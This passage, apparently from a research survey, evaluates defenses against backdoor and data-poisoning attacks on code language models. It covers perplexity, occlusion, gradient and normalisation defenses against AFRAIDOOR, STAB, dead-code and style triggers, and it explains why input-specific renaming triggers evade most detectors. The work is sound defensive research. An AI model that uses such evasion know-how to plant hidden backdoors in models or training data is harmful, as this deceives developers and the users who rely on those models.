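| | Grammar | 21.33 | 22.74 | 27.12 |
| | Fixed | 41.58 | 29.42 | 29.50 |
| Predicting names | AFRAIDOOR | 13.22 | 15.64 | 22.53 |
| | Grammar | 21.33 | 18.48 | 32.45 |
| | Fixed | 15.75 | 16.33 | 36.25 |

AFRAIDOOR has the lowest figure in every column, but the differences are often small. With CodeBERT, its figure is only about one point lower than the grammar trigger's in summarisation and the fixed trigger's in name prediction.

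A random ranking of tokens would also find some trigger words. The functions average about 130 tokens, so if AFRAIDOOR renames five variables that each occur four times, a random ranking would score about 15 percent. The results of 13 to 23 percent for AFRAIDOOR may therefore be little better than chance. A random ranking would score about 9 percent on a dead statement of a dozen tokens, so ONION finds dead code more often than chance.

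For both AFRAIDOOR and the grammar trigger, the CodeGPT figures are the same in the two tasks to two decimal places. They are also the same when the defender examines 1.5 times as many words. AFRAIDOOR chooses different names for different targets, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody may have copied the numbers from one task to the other.

The paper's introduction gives very different results for ONION in summarisation. It reports that ONION detected 2.55 percent of AFRAIDOOR's triggers, 91.30 percent of fixed triggers and 89.00 percent of grammar triggers. These figures are almost identical to the paper's results for spectral signatures at a 5 percent poisoning rate (2.66, 91.30 and 89.00 percent). The introduction evidently attributes them to the wrong defense, so the ONION table is the better source. The abstract of Yang and colleagues' 2024 journal version gives detection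 figures only for spectral signatures, so it neither repeats nor corrects the mistake.

Yang and colleagues also deleted the one to five most suspicious words from each triggered input and checked whether the model still gave the target output. With the fixed trigger, deleting one word stopped nearly every attack. With the grammar trigger, deleting one word stopped 3 percent of attacks in summarisation and 75 percent in name prediction. Deleting five words in summarisation and two in name prediction stopped more than 95 percent. AFRAIDOOR was much harder to stop, and deleting five words worked hardly any better than deleting one.

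These results are more favourable to ONION than the example from Sun and colleagues. The defender here deletes the highest-ranked words even if their scores are below zero, and doesn't have to find the whole trigger. A backdoored model has learned to respond to complete dead statements, so removing a few words from one can be enough to stop it from triggering the backdoor. AFRAIDOOR's trigger instead consists of several names that may each occur many times. Deleting five words out of 20 leaves most of the names in place, and a deleted name usually still appears elsewhere in the function.

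### Adding up the scores over a whole dataset

KillBadCode, the detector that Sun and colleagues developed, uses the same deletion test but combines the results from many functions. It cleans the training data before anyone trains a model on it. The steps are:

1. Train a small language model on about 2,000 clean functions. It is a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it.
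2. Split every function in the suspect dataset into tokens, which can be parts of names.
3. Delete each token in turn and record how far the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) falls. Ignore tokens whose deletion raises it.
4. Add up these falls for identical tokens across the whole dataset.
5. Flag the ten tokens with the highest totals.
6. Remove every example that contains a flagged token.

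If H(x) is the cross-entropy of function x, the total for a token w is

S(w) = Σ max(0, H(x) − H(x without token i))

where the sum covers every position i in every function x at which w occurs.

Removing whole examples avoids leaving trigger words behind. It also removes the false labels, which would stay in the dataset if the defender deleted only the flagged tokens.

Summing each token's scores over the whole dataset helps because many ordinary tokens look suspicious in a single function. One trigger in the tests is "rb", a fragment that the attacker adds to existing names. The ordinary token "hex" scored higher than "rb" in one function, but "rb" had the higher total.

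To see how the total depends on repetition, take an invented dataset of 100 poisoned functions, each with one trigger token, and suppose that deleting this token always lowers the cross-entropy by 0.05. Suppose also that the tenth-highest total among ordinary tokens is 0.8.

| Trigger | Functions with each token | Total for each token | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fragment every time | 100 | 5.00 | Yes |
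| One of five fragments, in equal numbers | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A different name every time | 1 | 0.05 | No |

The trigger token is equally unnatural in all three cases. The detector misses the different names only because no single one occurs often enough.

The same arithmetic suggests that KillBadCode should get worse at low poisoning rates, since the ordinary tokens' totals grow with the dataset while the trigger's total depends on the number of poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues found that recall for "rb" stayed at 100 percent when they varied the rate from 1 to 50 percent. But Wang and colleagues put only 20 altered functions into a training set of 300,000, a rate of 0.007 percent.

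### A small model works better than a large one

In a dataset poisoned with "rb", the 4-gram model found all the poisoned examples in 20 minutes and flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. When CodeLlama replaced the 4-gram model, the detector took 21 hours and flagged 93 percent of the clean examples. With CodeBERT, it flagged 65 percent of the clean examples and missed 40 percent of the poisoned ones.

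Sun and colleagues explain that a 4-gram model has very little context. An unfamiliar fragment gets a low probability and also disrupts the predictions for the next three tokens. A large model can use the rest of the function, so one odd fragment matters less. In their measurements, the 4-gram model's score for "rb" was more than ten times that of the next most suspicious token, while CodeBERT scored it lower than several ordinary tokens.

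A 4-gram model also has little chance of detecting a common name in the wrong role, because it uses only three tokens of context. Three tokens are enough to identify a rare fragment, but rarely enough to determine whether "data" is a sensible name for a variable that holds a file path.

How the detector splits code into tokens matters just as much. When Sun and colleagues switched from CodeLlama's tokenizer to CodeBERT's, average recall on the defect dataset fell from 100 to 8 percent. They attribute this to coarser splitting, which could hide a fragment inside a longer name. But recall also fell to 8 percent for the fixed dead code, whose words stand on their own, so coarser splitting can't easily explain the whole drop.

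### Perfect recall on five triggers

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode in 20 scenarios, combining five triggers with four tasks, with 1 percent of the training data poisoned. For two of the triggers, the attacker adds a fragment to a function or variable name, either the same fragment every time or one of five. Two more are the fixed and grammar triggers of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, and the last is a simple renaming attack from earlier work. The tasks are detecting defects, detecting duplicated code, searching for code and repairing bugs.

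KillBadCode reached 100 percent recall in all 20 scenarios. The table shows what percentage of the clean examples it flagged.

| Trigger | Defects | Duplicates | Search | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fragment added to names | 3.81 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| One of five fragments added to names | 5.18 | 11.98 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03 | 2.86 | 3.10 | 1.53 |
| Grammar dead code | 14.88 | 12.39 | 4.69 | 2.67 |
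| Simple renaming | 23.43 | 15.58 | 20.31 | 3.77 |

The paper's abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30 percent, but these 20 figures average 6.8 percent. At 8.30 percent, the defender would discard about eight clean examples for every poisoned one, so precision would be about 11 percent. The paper reports precision between 78 and 100 percent, which would be possible only if the test data contained about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Losing clean data did little harm. In code search, for example, the average score for clean queries was 80.2 before cleaning and 80.1 after.

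The results for bug repair cast some doubt on the perfect recall. The target output in that task was a short malicious program, which a model trained on clean data never produced. After KillBadCode had cleaned the data with five fragments, the retrained model still produced the program for 15 percent of triggered inputs, compared with 3 percent for the grammar trigger. The model could only have learned this program from poisoned examples, so some probably remained, unless the researchers counted near misses as successes. KillBadCode still stopped most of the attack, which had succeeded every time without the defense.

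KillBadCode ignores tokens with scores below zero, and every trigger token in the C function scored below zero, so it isn't obvious how it detects grammar triggers. Some of these tokens must score above zero in other functions, and the names of the mathematical functions are good candidates. The grammar uses only five of these names, and every sample contains one, so flagging all five would catch every poisoned example. Clean code that does arithmetic uses the same mathematical functions, which might also explain why grammar triggers lead to more false positives than the fixed trigger in all four tasks.

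### Rare tokens that recur

Three of the five triggers change names and add no statements, and KillBadCode detected them as reliably as dead-code triggers. Renaming alone therefore does not evade this defense. Detection requires an unusual token that recurs, such as the fixed fragment "rb".

An attacker could try a common token instead. Sun and colleagues tested "get", which appears in 61 percent of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet. The code still looked natural, but the attack worked poorly. A token that appears in most clean functions goes with many different outputs, so the model can't learn to associate it with just one.

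KillBadCode was also tested against an attacker who knows that the defender measures perplexity. This attacker chooses, from five fragments and all the variables in a function, the combination that gives the lowest perplexity. KillBadCode's recall still averaged 95 percent. The choice makes each poisoned function a little more natural, but the same five fragments recur throughout the dataset.

A single-token trigger thus has to be rare for the backdoor to work, but repeating a rare token exposes it. AFRAIDOOR may avoid this problem by combining several common names.

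### KillBadCode against AFRAIDOOR and STAB

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* tested KillBadCode on AFRAIDOOR, STAB, and both fixed and grammar-generated dead code, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. Across three datasets and two tasks, KillBadCode found at least 99.99 percent of the examples poisoned with either kind of dead code, but only 23 to 29 percent of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples and 18 to 24 percent of STAB's.

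Precision shows whether this is any better than flagging examples at random. The paper gives F1 scores, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, so precision is

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

For AFRAIDOOR in name prediction on Py150, recall is 27.20 percent and F1 is 14.40 percent, so precision is 0.144 × 0.272 / (0.544 − 0.144), or 9.8 percent. The next table gives the results for all triggers on this dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and the poisoning rate.

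| Trigger | Recall | F1 | Precision | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.99% | 40.42% | 25.3% | 15.5% |
| Grammar | 99.99% | 39.55% | 24.7% | 16.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 27.20% | 14.40% | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| STAB | 23.02% | 9.77% | 6.2% | 18.3% |

Flagging examples at random would give a precision of 5 percent. Against AFRAIDOOR, KillBadCode's precision is about twice that, and against STAB it is only slightly better than chance. In the other five combinations of dataset and task, its precision is 1.4 to 2.1 times chance against AFRAIDOOR and 0.9 to 1.8 times chance against STAB.

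Cleaning the data this way barely changes the poisoning rate, so the backdoors survive. After the defender removes everything that KillBadCode flags, 4.2 percent of the remaining Py150 examples are poisoned for AFRAIDOOR and 4.7 percent for STAB, compared with 5 percent before. STAB's developers report that its average attack success rate after the defense is 73 percent, while the rate for both kinds of dead code is zero. The defense lowered STAB's success rate against PLBART by only 5 to 9 percentage points.

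KillBadCode found nearly all the dead code, unlike spectral signatures in the same paper, so its failure against renaming probably wasn't due to a bad setup. It flagged a larger share of clean code than in most of the tests by Sun and colleagues, but this doesn't explain why it missed most of the renamed examples.

The STAB paper suggests that AFRAIDOOR is easier to detect than STAB because it chooses names one at a time, which tends to produce similar triggers. This fits how KillBadCode works. AFRAIDOOR chooses all its names for the same target, so some probably recur often enough to reach the top ten. If those names are also common in clean code, flagging them removes many clean functions too, which would explain the low precision.

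In name prediction on Py150, ONION found 39 percent of the fixed triggers and 34 percent of the grammar triggers, but only 11 percent of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples and 5 percent of STAB's. The same calculation gives a precision of 4.8 percent for AFRAIDOOR and 2.2 percent for STAB, so ONION did no better than chance against either.

### Asking a language model whether the names fit

A trigger that doesn't raise perplexity can still look wrong to a reader. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked six programmers to rate the naturalness of code in which an attacker had renamed identifiers, then compared the ratings with several automatic measures. Perplexity had almost no correlation with the ratings (rank correlation −0.06). EP-Shield, a language model the researchers trained to judge whether names suit their role, had a correlation of 0.67.

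Mu and colleagues studied renaming attacks that fool ordinary, unpoisoned models, for example by changing "swapBlank" to "swapBlace". They asked GPT-4 to rate the naturalness of programs altered by four such attacks on a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5. The average was about 1.2 for two of the attacks, 1.9 for ALERT, and 2.3 for Beam-Attack. The researchers conclude that most of these programs are detectable.

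The low ratings probably apply to AFRAIDOOR to some extent, because its attacker also chooses names for their effect on a model and checks only that they are legal and not already in use. GPT-4 rated most of ALERT's programs 1 or 2 even though ALERT tries to pick names that suit the context. The three engineers found hardly any of AFRAIDOOR's examples, but this is weak evidence that its names look natural, because nobody had told them to look at the names.

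However, GPT-4's prompt included the original program next to the altered one, which revealed the changed names. A defender wouldn't have the original and would have to distinguish an attacker's odd names from those that programmers choose themselves. The ratings were also higher in code summarisation, one of the two tasks used to test AFRAIDOOR, where 43 to 47 percent of Beam-Attack's programs scored above 2.

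False alarms would be manageable. When Mu and colleagues treated a score of 2 or less as a sign of an attack, EP-Shield wrongly flagged between 3.9 and 9.5 percent of clean programs, depending on the task. KillBadCode discards a similar share of clean code without much harm to the model. Mu and colleagues did not test AFRAIDOOR or any other poisoned training data, so it is unknown what share of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned functions a judge would flag without access to the originals. A new test could well give better results, because the study used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and current models understand code much better.

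EP-Shield can also replace suspicious names with more suitable ones. With CodeBERT as the victim, this restored the correct output for 91 to 99 percent of the altered programs, depending on the task. Renaming may work less well against a backdoor, because the victim in those tests had never learned to respond to the attacker's names. But renaming changes a variable everywhere in the function, while ONION deletes single words and leaves the variable's other occurrences in place.

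Unlike a renamed input, a poisoned training example also has a false label, which a language model could look for by comparing the code with its description. For example, it could flag a function that reverses strings but is described as loading data from the disk. This check wouldn't depend on the kind of trigger, but it would produce false alarms, since many honest descriptions are vague or out of date. It might also be less reliable against AFRAIDOOR than against dead code, because AFRAIDOOR's names are meant to make the function look as if it matches the false description.

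## Occlusion and attribution defenses and triggers spread through a function

Occlusion and attribution defenses test which parts of an input control the model's prediction, whereas spectral signatures and perplexity are used to find signs that a trigger is present. Occlusion removes or masks part of the input and checks whether the output changes. Attribution uses the model's gradients to estimate each part's influence. Both methods need a model that has already learned the backdoor.

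### Removing one line at a time

OSeqL, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built, checks inputs to a finished model that sorts code into two classes, such as vulnerable and safe. The steps are:

1. Run the whole function through the model and record the predicted class.
2. Delete one line, run the rest through the model, and record the class and the probability. Do this for every line in turn.
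3. Look for outliers among the probabilities.
4. Discard any outlier whose deletion doesn't change the predicted class.
5. From the remaining lines, pick the one whose deletion changes the probability most.
6. Show that line to a person, who decides whether it is dead code. If no line remains, report that the function has no trigger.

The simplest of OSeqL's three outlier tests uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which enclose the middle half of the probabilities. A probability is an outlier if it lies below Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). The other two tests gave similar results.

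The paper's main example is the 15-line C function with the unchecked memory request. The trigger is on line 6. The outlier limits are 0.000075 and 0.001475, which imply quartiles of 0.0006 and 0.00095, so deleting a typical line leaves the model almost certain that the function is safe. Line 6 is the only outlier, and deleting it changes the predicted class, so OSeqL reports it.

In another function with the same trigger, the quartiles are about 0.03 and 0.28, so ordinary lines also affect the prediction. Two neighbouring lines are outliers, and OSeqL picks the correct one because deleting it changes the prediction more.

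### High recall and many false alarms

Hussain and colleagues tested five models on two tasks: finding defects in C functions and deciding whether two Java functions are clones (different versions of the same code). Every trigger was a single line of dead code, such as an unused declaration or an assertion that is always true. The table shows the percentage of inputs that OSeqL flagged with the quartile test, after discarding reports of lines that contain only a curly brace.

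| Model | Defects, triggered | Defects, clean | Clones, triggered | Clones, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 99.8 | 27.2 | 100 | 86.4 |
| CodeT5 | 91.3 | 25.7 | 100 | 77.4 |
| PLBART | 98.8 | 43.2 | 100 | 63.2 |
| BART | 94.2 | 31.5 | 100 | 94.0 |
| RoBERTa | 99.2 | 46.5 | – | – |

RoBERTa has no clone results because it hardly learned the backdoor in that task.

The paper reports an average F1 score of 77.5 percent, which matches the average over both tasks after discarding the curly braces. Without that step, the average is 73 percent. Half of the test inputs contained triggers, so a detector that flagged everything would score 67 percent. OSeqL's scores for clone detection, between 68 and 77 percent, are therefore only slightly better than flagging every input.

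In practice, far fewer than half of all inputs would contain a trigger. If 100 of 10,000 functions contained one, OSeqL with CodeBERT would catch nearly all of them in defect detection. It would also flag about 2,700 clean functions, so a reviewer would have to dismiss about 27 false alarms for each real trigger.

Curly braces made up 39 percent of the false alarms in defect detection, and most of them were closing braces. Deleting one can leave invalid code, and the model's prediction may change for that reason alone. The remaining false alarms are harder to remove because a single line can legitimately determine whether a function is vulnerable. Some clean functions will therefore always have a line whose deletion changes the prediction.

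The choice of test inputs makes high recall almost inevitable. Hussain and colleagues kept only triggered inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. Deleting the trigger line restores the original input, so the class always changes, and OSeqL only has to identify the new probability as an outlier. Leaving out triggers that didn't work is reasonable, since they do no harm, but the results provide little evidence about triggers that can't be undone by deleting one line.

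### What happens when no single line matters

*Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), a classification of triggers, notes that the tokens of a trigger need not be consecutive, as with renamed variables. The invented probabilities below show how likely a model might be to call two functions vulnerable after a defender deletes each line. One function contains a dead statement on line 4, and the other contains five renamed variables.

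| Deleted line | Dead statement | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For the dead statement, the outlier threshold is 0.065, and only line 4 exceeds it. For the renamed variables, the threshold is about 0.14, and no line reaches it. Each deletion removes only a few uses of the new names, so the model still classifies the function as safe.

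A grammar trigger may fit on one line, but code formatters usually put a condition and its body on separate lines. Deleting only the condition makes the program always print or raise a message. Deleting only the body can leave an "if" with nothing after it, which is an error in Python. In Java, the next statement may become the body and never run. Any of these changes could affect the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

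OSeqL may still find a trigger that covers two lines. If the backdoor needs both lines, deleting either one turns it off, so both become outliers. This is plausible because removing a few words stopped most grammar triggers in the word-deletion test by Yang and colleagues, though it had little effect on AFRAIDOOR. A defender could also avoid the problem by deleting whole statements instead of lines.

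OSeqL also relies on a person to make the final decision. A condition that compares a sine with −28 looks strange to a programmer, even if a compiler can't rule it out. But a line with a renamed variable is live code that the function needs. Even if OSeqL flagged such a line, the reviewer would look for dead code, find none, and probably count the report as another false alarm.

Finally, OSeqL needs a model that outputs classes, but AFRAIDOOR's main tests use summaries and method names, where a model can give a very large number of different outputs. A defender could check whether deleting a line changes the output, but a clean function's summary may also be worded differently when the function loses a line. The detector would need to distinguish a small change of wording from a completely new description.

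### Masking every use of a name

*CodePurify* deals with some of these problems. It masks each complete statement as one unit, even if the statement covers several lines, and masks each identifier everywhere it occurs. It then measures how much masking each element changes the model's confidence in its original output. If one element's effect stands out, CodePurify replaces that element with a likely alternative predicted by a language model. For tasks with long outputs, it averages the confidence over all output tokens, so it doesn't need classes.

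CodePurify converts the confidence changes into shares that add up to 1 and treats low entropy as a sign that one element dominates. The printed formula doesn't identify such cases well. With 20 elements, the entropy is 3.00 if all have the same effect, 2.95 if one has the maximum effect and the others none, and 2.88 if five have the maximum effect. The recommended threshold of 0.1 is far below all three values, so the researchers probably scaled the numbers in a way the paper doesn't describe.

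The paper also tests OSeqL independently. The next table shows attack success rates (%) under defense, averaged over poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The renaming trigger in this test is a fixed name.

| Task and model | OSeqL, fixed dead code | OSeqL, grammar | OSeqL, renaming | CodePurify, fixed dead code | CodePurify, grammar | CodePurify, renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 50.8 | 56.0 | 94.9 | 31.7 | 41.7 | 53.6 |
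| Defects, CodeT5 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 92.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 69.8 | 14.3 | 98.2 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 75.5 | 32.7 | 99.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 16.1 |

OSeqL hardly affects the renaming trigger, even when the names are the same in every program. This is the best available evidence that deleting single lines fails when a trigger occurs in several places. Without identifier masking, CodePurify is also nearly useless against renaming.

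The results for dead code are harder to interpret because, in defect detection, even a model without a backdoor calls many vulnerable functions safe, and these errors count as successful attacks. Sun and colleagues put this error rate at 31 percent for a CodeBERT model trained on clean data. OSeqL may therefore have removed more triggers than the attack success rates of 51 to 71 percent suggest.

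CodePurify's 3.7 percent with CodeT5 looks too good for the same reason. The model's accuracy on clean code was only about 60 percent, so removing the triggers alone probably wouldn't make it classify 96 percent of the vulnerable functions correctly. CodePurify replaces whichever element affects the model's confidence most, which can change the prediction even if that element isn't the trigger. Every triggered function in the test was vulnerable, so any such change counted as a success for the defense.

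The models were about 97 percent accurate in clone detection, so ordinary errors can't explain OSeqL's poor results for fixed dead code in that task. The grammar trigger was much worse than the fixed one at evading OSeqL there. If each trigger covered two lines, the model may have learned to respond to either half of the fixed statement, because both halves were the same in every poisoned example, while half of a grammar trigger is a weaker clue. But this explanation is uncertain, because the two triggers evaded OSeqL about equally well in defect detection.

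The version of OSeqL in this test may also have been stricter than the original, which would make it miss more triggers of every kind. OSeqL reports a line only if deleting it changes the predicted class, so deleting reported lines from most clean pairs should have reduced accuracy sharply. Accuracy fell by only two or three points. Either this version flagged few clean pairs, or most of the pairs were non-clones whose class rarely changes.

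### Several names at once

CodePurify masks all uses of one variable at a time, while AFRAIDOOR renames all the local variables in a function. To see why this could matter, suppose a model's log-odds of calling a function safe are 0.9k − 1.5, where k is the number of renamed variables still visible. These numbers are also invented, and the formula gives each name the same effect.

| Variables masked, out of five | Probability of "vulnerable" |
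|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 82% |

Masking one of the five trigger variables changes the probability by six points, and masking an ordinary variable might do the same. The prediction changes only after the defender masks four of the five.

The influence is probably spread less evenly across the names in real functions. A variable that occurs ten times may matter far more than one that occurs twice, and a short function may have only one or two local variables. CodePurify could work well in such cases. But AFRAIDOOR is less reliable on short functions, so masking one name may help most on functions where the attack is weakest.

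Results on natural backdoors, which are patterns that control a model's output although nobody planted them, also suggest that CodePurify would have difficulty with AFRAIDOOR. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested CodePurify and several other defenses on these backdoors, and most didn't work consistently across tasks and models. AFRAIDOOR's names resemble natural backdoors in that they already push an unpoisoned surrogate towards the target. However, the attacker then strengthens this link by poisoning the training data, which might also make the backdoor easier to detect.

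### Finding influential tokens with gradients

CodeDetector, the defense in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, searches the training data for tokens that control a model's predictions. It first trains a model on the suspect dataset, then estimates each token's influence with integrated gradients. This method starts from a neutral input, such as a blank one, and moves towards the real input in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. For an input x, a neutral input x′ and a model output F, the score of component i is

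(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (the neutral input) to 1 (the real one). Components here are the numbers that represent each token, and adding up their scores gives the token's influence.

High influence isn't suspicious by itself, because a model should pay attention to important code. CodeDetector therefore takes every token with a normalised score above 0.5 and inserts it into all the functions in a test set. If the model's performance was p before and is pᵢ afterwards, the token counts as a trigger when

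(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ 0.3

For example, an accuracy of 60 percent would have to fall to 42 percent or less. CodeDetector then removes every training example that contains the token.

In the paper's tests at a poisoning rate of 2 percent, CodeDetector found every poisoned example for four of five kinds of trigger, including renamed identifiers and dead code. Precision was 89 percent for renaming and 74 percent for dead code. The dead code included made-up names such as "testo_init", which the model splits into smaller tokens. CodeDetector flagged both "testo" and "init", so it also removed clean functions that contained these tokens.

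For the remaining trigger, a language model wrote different code for each poisoned function, based on the code before it. CodeDetector's recall fell to 41 percent and its precision to 38 percent. It caught some poisoned examples because certain tokens appeared often in the generated code. Varying the text was enough to hide most of the poisoned examples, even though each trigger was still in one place.

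### When no token works alone

Sun and colleagues showed why CodeDetector has trouble with grammar triggers. They trained a clone detector on data poisoned with such triggers, then examined one trigger, a statement that raises an exception if the sine of 0.52 equals −28. When they inserted each of its tokens separately into the clean data, the most harmful token, "sin", lowered the F1 score by only 0.01. The complete statement reduced the score to almost zero.

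CodeDetector requires a relative drop of 0.3 to flag a token, so it would have flagged none of these. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because many harmless tokens could also change the score by 0.01. Sun and colleagues tried other thresholds in their wider tests and still got poor results.

They had to write their own version of CodeDetector for those wider tests, and CodeDetector's developers didn't confirm that it was correct. The test with separate tokens is more reliable because it depends only on the backdoored model and the rule that a single token must cause a large drop.

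The relevant property of a trigger is whether one token can identify it, not how many tokens it has. The statement with "testo_init" also has several tokens, but that rare name is enough to identify it. A grammar trigger uses words such as "if", "sin" and "Exception", which also appear in clean code, so the model has to learn the combination.

The same reasoning applies to AFRAIDOOR if its names are common. CodeDetector would probably find little effect when it inserted "data" into other functions, although it might catch a rare name that recurs in many poisoned examples.

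A defender could improve the method by copying a whole influential statement into clean functions. This should expose a grammar trigger, since the statement works wherever the attacker puts it. Copying a whole set of names is less promising, because the attacker chose them to fit the variables and surrounding code of one particular function.

Influence scores can also fail on a trigger with only one name. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested BKI, an earlier defense that removes training examples containing suspiciously influential words, on a bug-repair task with a fixed function name as the trigger. The attack still succeeded 74 to 86 percent of the time on four models, but never on a fifth, CodeGen. BKI was designed for an older kind of classifier, which may partly explain why it failed on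 the four models.

The same paper gives some evidence that triggers made of several names are harder to learn. Without a defense, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent (about 47 examples), AFRAIDOOR succeeded 6 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model, while fixed dead code succeeded 21 to 91 percent of the time. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, AFRAIDOOR succeeded 90 to 97 percent of the time.

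Some newer defenses still look for one decisive position. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents UNMASK, a defense for language models that can fill in missing text at any position. It gives a token a high score if masking it changes the output a lot and the token is weakly related to the rest of the input. The highest-scoring position is the suspected trigger. If a trigger is spread over several names that fit the surrounding code, each name could score low on both counts.

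### A test that would settle the question

No published work seems to test OSeqL or CodePurify against input-specific renaming. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* covers AFRAIDOOR and STAB but no occlusion defense. Ye and colleagues include AFRAIDOOR in their experiments, but none of the defenses they use (spectral signatures, activation clustering, and the newer BadActs and DAN) removes parts of the input. The claim that occlusion is weak against AFRAIDOOR is therefore an inference from how the trigger works and from OSeqL's failure against a fixed name.

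A direct test would start with models that have learned fixed dead code, grammar triggers, AFRAIDOOR and STAB equally well. For each triggered input, researchers would delete single lines, then complete statements. They would then mask every use of one variable, then of two, then three, until none of the original names remained. At each stage they would record how often the target output disappeared.

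Clean functions should go through the same steps, because removing names also changes ordinary predictions. Functions with random new names would also be a useful comparison, to separate the effect of the backdoor from that of odd naming. The researchers could then set each detector to flag, say, 5 percent of clean functions and compare recall. They should separately report triggers that failed to change the prediction instead of leaving them out.

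Trying every group of variables quickly becomes slow, because ten variables form 1,023 groups and the model has to process the function once for each. A faster search would mask the most influential variable, keep it masked, and look for the next one. This takes at most 55 runs for ten variables, though it could miss names that matter only in combination.

CodePurify's approach already solves most of the problem if masking one variable is usually enough to stop AFRAIDOOR, but if it usually takes four or five, searching for the names that form the trigger has little advantage over removing names from all code.

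## Style triggers and rewriting code into a standard form

A defender can stop some triggers without looking for them. One way is normalisation, which means rewriting all code into a standard form, both before training and when the deployed model receives it as input. For example, a tool could replace all local names with v1, v2 and so on, which removes anything the attacker put into them.

### One function, two triggers

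The table describes a short function that adds up a list of prices. The renamed version uses invented names that suggest loading data, and the last version contains a dead statement like those the grammar produces.

| Original | With a renaming trigger | With a dead-code trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Set total to 0 | Set data to 0 | Set total to 0 |
| | | If the sine of 0.62 exceeds 37.15, print "flag" |
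| For each price in prices: | For each file in batch: | For each price in prices: |
| add price to total | add file to data | add price to total |
| Return total | Return data | Return total |

After the tool has replaced the names, only two different versions remain:

| Original and renaming trigger | Dead-code trigger |
|---|---|
| Set v1 to 0 | Set v1 to 0 |
| | If the sine of 0.62 exceeds 37.15, print "flag" |
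| For each v2 in v3: | For each v2 in v3: |
| add v2 to v1 | add v2 to v1 |
| Return v1 | Return v1 |

The original and the renamed function are now identical, so no model can distinguish them. AFRAIDOOR's success rate would fall to the rate at which the model gives the target output for code without a trigger. Renaming leaves the dead statement unchanged because it contains no local names.

Rewriting the training data also leaves the false labels in place. If the attacker poisoned 5 percent of the examples, 5 percent of the functions still have the same wrong description, though it no longer correlates with any pattern in the names. The model might occasionally produce that description for a difficult function.

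The tool can't rename library functions or anything that other files refer to. This limit doesn't help AFRAIDOOR, which renames only local variables, but a trigger in a function's own name would survive if the tool didn't rename functions.

### Triggers made of ordinary code

In the style triggers that Ye and colleagues studied, the attacker writes an ordinary construct in a rare but equivalent way throughout the function, such as "i = i + 1" where most programmers write "i++". Ye and colleagues list 25 such patterns of nine types, which cover naming, declarations, arithmetic and loops. The triggers contain no dead code, and most of them don't depend on names.

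The researchers selected patterns that are rare in public code and that a model learns quickly. When 60 percent of the clean examples already contained the pattern, the average attack success rate fell below 50 percent. They measured learning speed by how far the model's error on triggered examples fell in the first few passes through the data. Across 15 triggers, this measure had a correlation of 0.84 with attack success in clone detection and 0.79 in defect detection. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the models trained for only three passes, so the measure overlaps heavily with the result it predicts.

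At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, style triggers succeeded 93 to 99.7 percent of the time on CodeBERT, depending on the task. At 1 percent, they succeeded 70 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 percent for dead code. The dead code was a fixed statement, so the study doesn't compare style triggers with grammar-generated dead code.

Small differences in these results mean little, because the paper's tables give different success rates (59, 75, 77 and 86 percent) for what appears to be the same style trigger, model and dataset at a 1 percent poisoning rate. The paper also lists C++ triggers for one dataset that it describes as Java, and Python triggers for another, so some patterns may not have been rare in the code that contained them.

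### Four detectors and twenty readers

Ye and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer defenses, BadActs and DAN, which also use a model's activations. BadActs looks for activations outside the range that clean code produces, and DAN measures how far an example lies from clean examples. The table shows the percentage recall at a poisoning rate of 10 percent. The last column shows the percentage of clean examples flagged in the style-trigger tests.

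| Model and defense | AFRAIDOOR | Fixed dead code | Style | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, spectral signatures | 81.7 | 43.6 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| CodeT5, activation clustering | 44.7 | 40.0 | 16.1 | 23.2 |
| CodeT5, BadActs | 67.0 | 51.6 | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| CodeT5, DAN | 71.8 | 73.2 | 21.1 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder, spectral signatures | 43.6 | 23.2 | 30.3 | 3.3 |
| StarCoder, activation clustering | 99.3 | 100 | 48.4 | 26.5 |
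| StarCoder, BadActs | 45.4 | 62.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| StarCoder, DAN | 45.4 | 62.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

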